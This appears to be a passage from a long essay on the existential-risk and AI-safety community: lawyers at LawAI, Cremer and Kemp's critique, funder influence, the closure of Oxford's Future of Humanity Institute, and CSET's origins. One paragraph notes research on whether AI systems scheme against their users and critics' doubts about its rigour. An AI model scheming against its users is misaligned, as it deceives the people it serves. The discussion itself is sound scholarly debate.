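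Bliss also interviewed 53 people. Some were the project's staff, affiliates and summer fellows, and the rest were legal and political advocates elsewhere. They had 18 full-time employers between them and were based on every continent except Antarctica. All of them volunteered, but he does not explain how he found the people outside the project or say how many of the 53 were lawyers.

He began each interview by asking how the person had become interested in existential risk, but he doesn't report how many came through effective altruism. He describes the group as roughly a subset of the EA community. Many participants hesitated to call themselves effective altruists, so probably fewer use the label than have learned EA methods.

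Bliss disclosed that he agrees existential risk matters, that he contributed to the project's strategy discussions after the observation period, and that he invited participants to comment on a draft. The same organisation, now called the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists him as a research affiliate in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). His closeness to the group gave him access to private discussions, but it also makes his praise for the participants' reasoning less reliable than his description of it.

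### From pandemics to AI

The Legal Priorities Project started by asking which cause to choose, whereas most lawyers who work for social change start with one they already care about. It used a procedure that Bliss calls the "priorities methodology" and traces to effective altruism. Its members first discussed their moral values, then compared problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, the same criteria Open Philanthropy uses. After choosing a problem, they worked backwards from the final goal to the tasks it required, and asked what would happen if they didn't do each one. For example, they debated at length whether commenting on a proposed UN declaration on future generations would change anything, and how else they could use the time.

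Few public interest lawyers make decisions this formally. Bliss cites a 2008 study by Deborah Rhode in which only 14 percent of public interest law organisations had extensive formal decision-making processes.

During Bliss's study, the procedure led the project to shift its main focus from engineered pandemics to AI. Its members had started with pandemics because they thought lawsuits over unsafe laboratory practices could help. They already considered AI highly important and neglected, but saw less that a lawyer could do about it until new openings for legal and political action appeared. Effective altruism therefore led the lawyers to rank AI near the top, but they acted on that ranking only after circumstances outside the movement had changed.

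Effective altruism had earlier steered lawyers away from work on existential risk. Participants recalled that law students interested in the movement used to be told to take well-paid jobs and donate the money. One participant said the prevailing view was that "litigation is useless, law is useless".

### Whom the lawyers represent

People who have not been born "don't get to chime in because: no time travel", as one participant put it. Unlike a client, they cannot reject a settlement or dismiss the lawyer.

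In court, the lawyers would usually need a living plaintiff, whose interests might conflict with those of future people. Someone infected in a laboratory accident might want quick compensation, while the lawyers might prefer a slow case that forces other laboratories to be safer. An internal report at the project warned against overriding or misrepresenting plaintiffs, as lawyers had done in some civil rights cases.

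Participants found it harder to say what they owed to future people as a group. Bliss proposed the term "astronomical value accountability", after the enormous number of people who might one day live. Participants disliked the term because it implied that effects on the far future matter more than anything else, which most of them doubted. One suggested "internal accountability", meaning that lawyers who can get no feedback from the people they serve have to rely on the integrity of their own moral reasoning. That term is candid, but it leaves nobody outside the group able to tell the lawyers they are wrong. Some participants rejected the word "represent" altogether because they thought it implied the duties a lawyer owes a client, which nobody can fulfil without hearing from the client.

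The lawyers also have to guess what future people would want, although human values have changed greatly over the centuries. Participants said future people would want their basic needs met and their options kept open. Preventing extinction serves both aims, but these aims don't determine how much people alive today should give up for a small reduction in risk, or whether a lawyer should work on pandemics or AI.

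One participant thought it "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people alive today, given how badly they judge unlikely disasters. Most felt accountable to living people as well, since a catastrophe could kill them. Some reminded themselves that the $5,000 they might spend on an event could instead save a child's life.

They also worried about who was making these decisions. The community was disproportionately white, male and from rich countries, and some diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals on existential risk because they had more immediate problems and distrusted the idea's origins. One member of the project, from Kenya, ran an eleven-week fellowship for about 60 law students in Nairobi. At first, some found longtermism "almost ridiculous" compared with poverty, hunger and corruption. By the end, according to the organiser's survey, the fellows rated people in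 the far future as the cause most deserving of concern, and several later took jobs related to existential risk. This is unusually direct evidence that a course changed people's priorities, though it comes from the person who taught it. The fellowship does less to address the problem of accountability, because persuading students of a view is not the same as asking for their views.

### Four norms

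Bliss identified four norms in the group's culture that support how it chooses priorities. He did not measure how long anyone stayed in the work, so the claims below about staying are based on what participants said and on inference.

He calls the first the uncertainty norm. Participants often reminded each other not to overstate their confidence, and one said that "anyone who comes across as overly certain will be greeted with suspicion". The norm made it easier to switch from working on pandemics to working on AI, because nobody had to admit they had been foolish. It could also make people restless. One participant said you have to commit to a path for some time rather than change direction every few weeks. Participants hid their doubts from officials, because policymakers disliked talk of uncertainty.

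Bliss uses "deliberative rationality" to mean slow, explicit reasoning in place of strong feeling. Participants feared that emotion would pull them towards familiar causes. One worked full-time on existential risk but felt more attached to their donations to fight global poverty, explaining that "my head is with longtermism". Donating gave that person an outlet for feelings the job did not satisfy, which may have made it easier to stay in the job.

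Supportive dissent combines constant criticism with unusual warmth. Weekly meetings opened with "achievements and gratitude", when people talked about their health, children, pets and favourite baking shows. Later in the same meetings, they often asked for a round of counterarguments. A researcher hired to advance longtermism saw looking for evidence against it as part of the job. Another participant said that anyone who proved AI safety was not a big risk "would be celebrated". Bliss gives no example of this, and one participant worried that the group was too nice for people to disagree openly. Bliss still found more questioning of basic assumptions there than in academia.

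Under the epistemic identity norm, shared standards of reasoning hold the group together, rather than shared conclusions. "We unite around our epistemic norms," one participant said. Someone who had joined protests for criminal justice reform missed the "certainty and a sense of belonging and having a clear enemy", but was glad to have found people who cared about reasoning. Others described discovering the community as finding a home. A lawyer with this kind of loyalty can switch to working on a different risk without losing friends, though participants acknowledged that too weak an identity might leave people unmotivated.

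These norms qualify the remark by one of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees that effective altruists tend to stick with governance. The lawyers Bliss met were committed to a method of choosing problems, which kept them working on catastrophes in general but gave them a reason to stop working on any particular catastrophe.

### Civil rights, marriage equality and animal welfare

Civil rights lawyers also claimed to speak for people with little political power, and some existential risk lawyers see themselves as continuing that tradition. But unlike future generations, the people civil rights lawyers represented could object in time to what was done on their behalf. In 1976 the legal scholar Derrick Bell criticised civil rights lawyers for pursuing school integration when Black Southerners had clearly preferred to concentrate on the quality of education.

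Scholars have also faulted civil rights lawyers for relying too much on courts and discouraging grassroots organising. Lawyers in the United States campaign for same-sex marriage instead combined lawsuits with local legislative campaigns that built public support, which may have helped persuade the Supreme Court to rule in their favour in 2015. Participants in Bliss's study had read this research and planned to combine litigation with policy work, but they were wary of a mass campaign, which they feared would politicise the subject and weaken their method. Bliss points out that their norms are almost the exact opposite of what usually builds a movement, namely a strong group identity, a simple message and emotional appeal.

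Animal welfare is the closest comparison, because animals can't instruct a lawyer either. But people can see animals suffer. A participant who had worked in that movement recalled that advocates would often "cry together" in meetings, and found nothing similar in work on existential risk.

Bliss also connects the group to Posner's 2004 complaint that lawyers are trained to defend a position rather than find out whether it is true. Posner hoped that law schools would recruit more scientists. The lawyers in this study mostly had no scientific background and had learned to think about probabilities from effective altruism. This may be the movement's clearest contribution to them, since neither law school nor legal practice would normally have taught it.

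### Objections to speaking for future people

The main legal criticism comes from a debate about climate change. In *Against future generations* (2022), Stephen Humphreys of the London School of Economics argued that appeals to future people let governments appear responsible while they avoid urgent duties to people alive now. In *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023), Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla replied that he had overlooked much of the thinking on the subject, including Indigenous law, and that the idea of future generations can help bring about justice if those who use it stay in contact with the communities most affected. Humphreys answered them and another critic, Peter Lawrence, in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023).

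The objection has less force against existential risk lawyers than against a government that postpones cutting emissions, because a pandemic or a misaligned AGI could kill the people alive today. It has more force when lawyers justify their choice of risk mainly by the number of people who might live later. Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues also set a condition in their reply that these lawyers find hard to meet, since no community has experienced human extinction.

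*No Future for Future Generations* (Jones, 2025) objects that the idea of future generations in international environmental law includes only some humans and leaves out other species. Many of Bliss's participants would accept the point about species, as they wanted to protect future animals and possibly sentient AI too. It is harder for them to answer the objection that some humans are left out, because so few of them come from poorer countries.

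Lawrence's book argues for formal representation of future people and looks for models in UN institutions that already represent vulnerable groups indirectly. A public representative with a defined mandate would still have to guess what they want, but other institutions could at least question or replace that representative.

Courts have so far given future people a limited role. Researchers cited by Bliss found references to future generations in 81 national constitutions, but participants did not assume that judges would enforce them. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that states must consider the interests of future generations when carrying out their legal obligations. International Law Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* (2026) explains that the court treated fairness between generations as a guide to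 interpreting existing rules, but one that cannot override them. Lawyers can therefore cite the interests of future people when arguing about what a treaty means, but not to create a new legal duty.

### The Institute for Law & AI in 2026

The Legal Priorities Project stopped searching for the best cause when it became LawAI. In *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, LawAI explains that it had looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge, and saw a lack of rigorous legal research on it. Its principles still include admitting uncertainty, welcoming disagreement and treating colleagues kindly, but a lawyer there who came to think that pandemics mattered more would now probably have to work elsewhere.

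Its public language has changed too. An EA Forum entry once described its aims as mitigating existential risk and promoting the flourishing of future generations. LawAI now says it promotes "security, welfare, and the rule of law". In its annual report for 2025, it does not mention effective altruism, and "existential risk" appears only in a former fellow's biography. The new wording is consistent with the advice of the official who told Nathan and Hyams to avoid talk of global catastrophe, though LawAI does not give its reasons for the change.

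The organisation grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and spent $5.1 million. It thanks a "diverse group" of donors without naming them, so its report does not show how much of the money came from funders tied to effective altruism. Fellowship applications rose from 638 the year before to 6,089, partly because of a new winter programme, though the summer fellowship alone received 4,971.

During Bliss's study, the project had hired a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer to plan lawsuits. The team soon turned to advising on laws and regulations, which is now much of what LawAI does. Its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. LawAI does not say which parts of the code reflect Winter's advice, so his influence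 on the text is hard to judge. In Washington, LawAI's lawyers briefed congressional staff on a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws and argued that it raised problems under Senate rules.

LawAI's influence through people is easier to trace. Two of its former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more scholars and a former summer fellow had accepted jobs there for 2026. LawAI also develops its own proposals, such as "law-following AI", or designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions. Its theme for 2026 is "radical optionality", which means giving governments the information and powers to respond later without committing them to strict rules now. Bliss's participants had used a similar idea when they guessed that future people would want their options kept open, though regulators, unlike future people, can be asked whether they agree.

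## The dispute over who defines existential risk research

The lawyers in Bliss's study worried that nobody outside their group could tell them they were wrong about what future people want. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a similar complaint about the whole study of existential risk. They argue that a small group with unusual moral views and a few rich backers has decided what counts as an existential catastrophe, and so which risks get attention. Cremer and Kemp were early-career researchers in the field when they released the first version as a preprint in 2021. The preprint set off a second dispute, about whether people who depend on those backers can safely criticise them.

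### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant school the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think people could use technology to become something better than human, for instance by living far longer or as digital minds. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so adding happy people improves the world. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the far future. Anyone who accepts all three beliefs will see a future full of happy posthumans as enormously valuable, and its loss as about the worst thing that could happen. Cremer and Kemp don't claim that every author holds all three. They find the clearest statement of the approach in Bostrom's early papers, and much of it in Ord's *The Precipice* and Karnofsky's essays.

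Cremer and Kemp's main evidence is Bostrom's definition of existential risk. In 2013 he defined it as a threat of extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to the potential of intelligent life for "desirable future development". He tied that potential to "technological maturity", roughly the greatest achievable economic productivity and control over nature. By this standard, a nuclear war that kills everybody and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology are both existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same category. Outcomes in one category need not be equally bad, but Bostrom has suggested that the universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> happy simulated lives, and compared with a number that large, the difference between these two nearly disappears.

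Ord does not specify what "humanity's long-term potential" means in his definition. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can know whether this potential is safe before deciding what it consists of. They accept that people with very different moral views can agree that extinction would be bad, but expect much less agreement about anything short of it. They write, for example, that someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality need not abhor a future without industry. A reader on the EA Forum answered that almost half of all children would die in such a future, which was abhorrent enough. This is a good reply to the example, but it also illustrates Cremer and Kemp's general point, because the reader had to say what makes a future good to call this one a catastrophe.

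They want researchers to keep these questions apart. Scientists can study how likely a catastrophe is, or how it might lead to extinction, without settling how bad extinction would be or what kind of society is best. Keeping the questions apart would also help journalists, who keep misreporting Ord's 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

### Hazards, vulnerabilities and bans

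Cremer and Kemp also think the field assesses risk crudely. Its best-known books list hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AGI and asteroids, and discuss whether each could kill everyone. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also consider who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and what effects the response might have. For example, if governments were cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a nuclear war that stopped the spraying for years would make temperatures jump when people could least cope. Someone who studied the two hazards separately would miss this danger and might judge the spraying fairly safe.

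They say this habit of looking for a single cause of extinction favours speculative risks. Climate change ranks lower because researchers have a lot of data on it and can't find a direct route to extinction, while AI stays near the top partly because nobody can rule out scenarios in which it kills everyone. This objection has lost some force since 2021, because researchers can now run experiments on very capable AI systems. Estimating the probability of extinction from those experiments still takes a lot of judgement.

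Another complaint is that the field treats dangerous technology as unstoppable. Many of its writers recommend "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing down risky ones, and pay little attention to bans. Cremer and Kemp point to a 1976 treaty against modifying the environment for military purposes, which seems to have curtailed research on weather weapons after the United States had tried them in Vietnam. One EA Forum reader thought it egregious that Cremer and Kemp called the case for differential development unclear after consulting so many experts. Their description of the field's attitude to bans fits 2021 better than 2026, since ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute now both want superintelligence banned.

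Cremer and Kemp also warn that a remedy can be worse than the risk. In 2019 Bostrom discussed technologies that would by default destroy civilisation, and concluded that controlling them would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, perhaps through wearable cameras and microphones that he called "freedom tags". His argument applied only if such technologies exist, and Cremer and Kemp fear that a government would ignore that condition. They cite as a precedent the United States, which responded to the threat of nuclear war by giving one person the power to launch an attack and by building a large system of secrecy. They object to expected-value reasoning too, because a vast imagined future can make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile.

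### Who should choose

Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Most researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from technology fortunes. Some donors also have formal roles. Jaan Tallinn, a technology millionaire, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Elon Musk sat on its advisory board. The field's moral views are unusual even among philosophers. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians.

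They recommend hiring people with more varied backgrounds and putting policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens before governments adopt them. They argue that the people who will bear a risk should decide whether to take it, and that voters are unlikely to approve a plan that might kill many of them. They also expect these changes to lead to better decisions, citing a mathematical model in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a less diverse group whose members are individually more able. But the model assumes that everyone is trying to solve the same problem, and much of this dispute is about what the problem is.

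Posner and Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt that voters would do better, since voters hardly ever punish politicians for ignoring a rare disaster. Cremer and Kemp answer that citizens are often more cautious than their governments and tend to become more concerned once they have time to deliberate. Their examples are mostly familiar dangers such as climate change and nuclear weapons, so it is less clear how an assembly would treat a risk its members had never heard of. Another reader complained that the paper doesn't explain how people not yet born would take part, which is a problem an assembly can't solve, although it can reject what the experts propose.

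### The reception of the paper

Cremer's EA Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, describes what happened before the paper was published. More than 20 people reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and the published text was version 28. Many reviewers who were effective altruists argued with the paper carefully and improved it. Others, often senior scholars, told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist and that the community welcomed criticism, and then tried to stop them from publishing. Cremer says they did this largely because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. She did not know whether the fear was justified, and she doesn't report a threat from any funder. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

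Several funders replied under the post. Will MacAskill said he was sorry about the lost time and offered to fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. The head of EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation, also wanted to pay for critiques. Another grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count as "a black mark" in any of their decisions. A representative of Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned of the funders' anger did not speak for the foundation. These replies don't contradict Cremer's account, since researchers may fear funders who would have been tolerant. A public promise probably helps, but applicants who are later turned down will seldom know why.

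Other readers thought the paper was not very good. One said it tried to cover too much, often backed claims with a citation or two instead of an argument, and ignored the obvious replies. This reader blamed the hostility on those faults and added that funders may rightly stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments, especially harmful ones. Some commenters found that alarming. One wrote that if the view were common among effective altruists, it would be evidence for Cremer's complaint.

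People who judge critics on quality apply their own idea of a good argument, which is part of what the critics dispute. Cremer thought the standard was uneven, because her reviewers had demanded very strong proof of the value of democracy, while the field had adopted differential technological development with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. She wanted effective altruists to break up the big funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and make funding decisions transparent.

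### How a community makes experts

Unlike Cremer and Kemp, who wrote as participants, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy came to the subject as outside researchers. In a 2024 paper, they treat AI safety as an "epistemic culture", meaning the practices by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single community, and describe four places where it forms and spreads its beliefs.

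Online forums and career advising bring people into the community. In the paper's opening example, a computer science student reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, follows debates online, and decides on a career reducing risks from AI. AI forecasts put numbers on the community's expectations, such as the chance of AGI by a certain year. Research papers turn its concerns into technical problems, which members discuss on the same forums. Prize competitions offer money for work on questions the organisers choose. These activities support one another. A forecast can persuade a student to change careers, and the student may later write papers that other people use in their forecasts. Ahmed and her colleagues add that members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and that money from the FTX Future Fund expanded the community's reach in 2022, before FTX collapsed.

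The study is a qualitative description, so it can show how beliefs circulate but not whether they are false. Epidemiologists also have training programmes, forecasts, journals and prizes, so having these doesn't show that a field is closed to contrary evidence. The AI safety community sometimes considers such evidence. Open Philanthropy's own contest, for example, drew the sceptical forecast by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine the rival community of AI ethics researchers in depth, so readers can't tell whether AI safety is unusually closed.

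*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares effective altruism across three fields: neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. It combines three projects with more than 200 interviews between them. In each field, effective altruists claimed that a well-informed outsider with the right method could set priorities better than the established experts.

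Tropical diseases already had established experts who could push back. Global health campaigners had used the word "neglected" for illnesses overshadowed by malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, counted those three diseases as neglected too, reasoning that they were also underfunded. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on these diseases. People who worked on cultured meat liked the money but did not always like the donors. One complained that people who knew little about the field were "making some little, tiny equation" to justify their spending.

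AI safety had hardly any established experts who could object. Karnofsky concluded in 2016 that no academic field specialized in the risks from advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy therefore paid to develop that expertise. A funder probably has more power in AI safety than in global health, because it helps choose the experts whose advice it will later take.

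The interviews also partly support what Cremer and Kemp say about the role of moral views. A computer science student had doubted the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. Thinking about population ethics, the study of how to value possible future people, convinced him to work on it. But the interviewees were not dogmatic. One called large expected values "magic numbers", and another wondered how far a clever person without training could get by reading.

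Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, makes a harsher charge. After four years of reading the movement's forums and websites, she analysed 4,836 texts and concluded that it had always emphasised global poverty to the public and new recruits, and AI and existential risk to committed members. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk, which she treats as describing a recruitment funnel. Her evidence shows that leaders cared about AI from the beginning, but it is weaker on whether they intended to mislead. MacAskill could equally have been describing ordinary persuasion, and by her own account the movement's leaders have publicly complained that people wrongly think it is only about poverty.

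### Influence without orders

Funders can change what a field believes without telling anyone what to conclude, because researchers with two good ideas tend to pursue the one that someone will pay for. Funding kept one computer science professor away from AI safety, effective altruism's main cause. He told Taillandier and colleagues that he might be working on it if he were a better person, but that he would lose his funding and could no longer support as many students.

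The Future of Humanity Institute had the same problem with academic funders. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that staff in the early years sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. A European Union grant paid for research on the ethics of human enhancement, and the staff tried to use the project as cover for working on the questions that really interested them. Outsiders on appointment panels also limited whom the institute could hire. Private donors later freed it from many of these constraints, but it then had to consider what those donors wanted.

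Hiring can shift opinion in a field even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of 100 equally good applicants think AI is the greatest risk and the other half think pandemics are. If a funder pays for 35 jobs in AI and 15 in pandemics, and people take jobs that match their concerns, 70 percent of those hired will put AI first when the field is surveyed. The funder may then read the survey as independent support for its priorities.

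Silence can mislead in a similar way. If ten people share an objection but keep quiet for fear of losing a grant, each will think the other nine agree with the funder. Cremer says that many effective altruists thanked her privately for writing what they would not dare to write, and that some asked her not to link their names to the arguments. Karnofsky once took AI researchers' silence to mean that they had good objections to MIRI, and a funder can make the opposite mistake of taking silence for agreement.

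All of this would look much the same if the funder were right and researchers had sincerely come to agree. To tell the difference, someone could compare what researchers say under their own names with what they say anonymously. One survey method hides each person's answer to the sensitive question even from the people running the survey. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "Funders exaggerate the risk from AI". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement. If only 10 percent will say so openly, about 20 percent are hiding their view.

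Following the same people over time would also help. People who already agree with a funder are more likely to apply for its money, so comparing grantees with everyone else proves little. But if researchers' stated beliefs changed whenever they switched funders, or when a funder changed its priorities for reasons unrelated to the evidence, honest agreement would be a poor explanation for why their views match their funders'. Funders could run a test themselves by asking reviewers to score anonymous proposals that are equally rigorous but reach different conclusions. Neither Ahmed's group nor Taillandier's ran tests like these.

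The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford centre close to effective altruism, lists among its staff's publications David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* and *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, both of which attack arguments that many longtermists rely on. Open Philanthropy supported the institute in February 2023 and later recommended a further £2.4 million. This is some evidence against the idea that funders silence critics. But besides criticising the field's ideas, Cremer and Kemp had questioned who should control it, and funders may find that harder to accept.

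### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

Most of the evidence suggests that Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute because of a long quarrel over administration, not as a verdict on the techno-utopian approach. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, blamed "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", a phrase the Oxford Times quoted. Oxford said only that it had decided on closure after one of its regular reviews of how it organises research, and that the institute had made an important contribution. Bostrom reports that the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

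*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, is the fullest account, though it draws mostly on former staff because the head of the faculty declined to comment. The institute's staff wanted to hire quickly and work with outside groups, and they found the university maddening. They once calculated that receiving a small grant took as much administration as reading and writing 308 emails, and they named this unit "the Oxford". One researcher had to abandon plans to expand a Covid-19 forecasting project because the university found it too difficult to accept the donation.

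The faculty also complained that staff travelled without risk assessments, used Gmail instead of the university's system, and left a phone contract running at the faculty's expense. One former member wrote that the institute constantly suffered for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Niel Bowerman, who was assistant director there before he ran 80,000 Hours, thought the faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals, while the institute wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world".

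In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, knowing that a critic was about to release it, and apologised. In the email he said that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The university suspended and investigated him, then told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email came out, so the email cannot have started the trouble, though it added to it.

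The episode also shows that the funder's power was limited. The institute asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university reacted badly, and the freeze continued.

Most of the Future of Humanity Institute's people continued their work elsewhere after it closed. The Centre for the Governance of AI had already become a separate organisation. Ord works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company trying to build safe AI. Other alumni work at AI companies, in think tanks and in government. *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* reports that Bostrom resigned from the university.

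The Global Priorities Institute also closed, at the end of July 2025. In little more than a year, Oxford had lost two centres where people could study these questions with a university's protection and some obligation to publish in journals. Many of the centres' former staff now depend on companies or donors, which makes Cremer and Kemp's worry about independence more serious than it was in 2021.

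### Insularity and the split with AI ethics

More recent criticism focuses on the close ties between people in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which donors tied to effective altruism fund much of the training and research, and colleagues often live with or date one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, has hired people from the companies that build them, from Open Philanthropy and from 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, so the article is a small sign that Open Philanthropy's grantees can criticise the field.

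The article's main example of funders shaping a topic is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language models complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." But as Hendrycks's criticism shows, not everyone in AI safety shares the enthusiasm, and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of this work.

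Many safety researchers skip peer review and post their results online. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Speed is a reasonable excuse if AGI may be close, but it is less convincing when researchers are looking for something they already fear. A group of critics compared research on whether AI systems scheme against their users with ape language studies from 50 years ago, in which researchers who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. These critics take scheming seriously and want more careful experiments. Reviewers who don't share the worry would be useful for this work, even if they reviewed it after publication.

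AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, and their field and AI safety have often been hostile to each other. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) suggest ending the division by counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. Someone who checks hiring software for bias would then belong to the field as much as someone who studies AGI. Critics can't easily accuse them of dismissing extinction, since Kirk-Giannini co-wrote a 2024 paper on the arguments for catastrophic risk from AI. Their definition would stop one group from claiming the word "safety" for itself. It would also make spending harder to interpret, because a large budget for AI safety might include almost nothing for catastrophic risk.

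In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for common ground between AI ethics and AI safety in the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and the websites of selected laboratories and researchers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and present harms, while safety papers dealt more with anticipating what capable systems might do. Papers in both fields raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

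Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the fields can treat each other. They can try to discredit each other, refuse to engage, or share conferences while talking past each other. The fourth is "critical bridging", in which they state their disagreements openly and work together where they can, for example by jointly designing tests of AI systems. If a company lets outside auditors examine its models, the same access can help both those checking for racial bias and those checking whether the models could help someone make bioweapons.

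The study leaves out blog posts, where much of the argument in AI safety takes place, and its choice of laboratories depends on a prior judgment about who belongs to the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also chose to look for shared problems and leave differences in moral outlook to others. Cremer and Kemp care most about those differences. Two researchers can agree on every detail of an audit and still disagree about whether the next million dollars should go to reducing bias in hiring software or to preventing extinction, and about who should decide.

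## Fellows and think tanks in Washington and London

Few officials have time to follow an academic dispute about what counts as an existential catastrophe, so they rely on their staff and the think tanks they know. Since 2019, Open Philanthropy has funded many of both in Washington. Philanthropists spent less in London, where the government itself hired several people from the same circles.

### The Georgetown think tank

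Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to open the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019, according to the grant record, Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who provide most of the money Open Philanthropy gives away. Georgetown University said the grant would create the country's largest centre on AI and policy. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction.

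Open Philanthropy later added $42 million, and CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. The Hewlett Foundation, a large general-purpose funder, committed $5 million over five years to the centre's work on AI and cybersecurity, a large grant for a think tank but only about a twentieth of CSET's total.

CSET's next director, Dewey Murdick, argued that such large, long grants let researchers choose their own topics instead of chasing the next contract. He may well be right, and it is hard to find a CSET report devoted to warning about human extinction. But Open Philanthropy had already made the choices that mattered most to it by picking the subject and backing Matheny. By the time of the second large grant, the centre had more than 50 full-time staff, and former staff worked at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress.

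Benjamin Buchanan's move is the best documented of these. Matheny, who held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Buchanan, who directed the CSET project that Hewlett supported, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. The documents behind the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government repaid it each month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his time in the White House, which weakens the suggestion that a foundation did.

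Buchanan later helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Critics see a commercial motive, since Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep export controls. The dates don't support this very well. The main controls came out in October 2022, long before the letter, and Buchanan had written about export controls as a tool of AI policy in a 2020 CSET paper, before Anthropic existed. It is more plausible that the idea reached government through CSET than that Buchanan was doing an investor a favour. National security officials with no interest in effective altruism also wanted to slow China down, so the idea could also have reached government without CSET.

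Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

### Horizon's fellows

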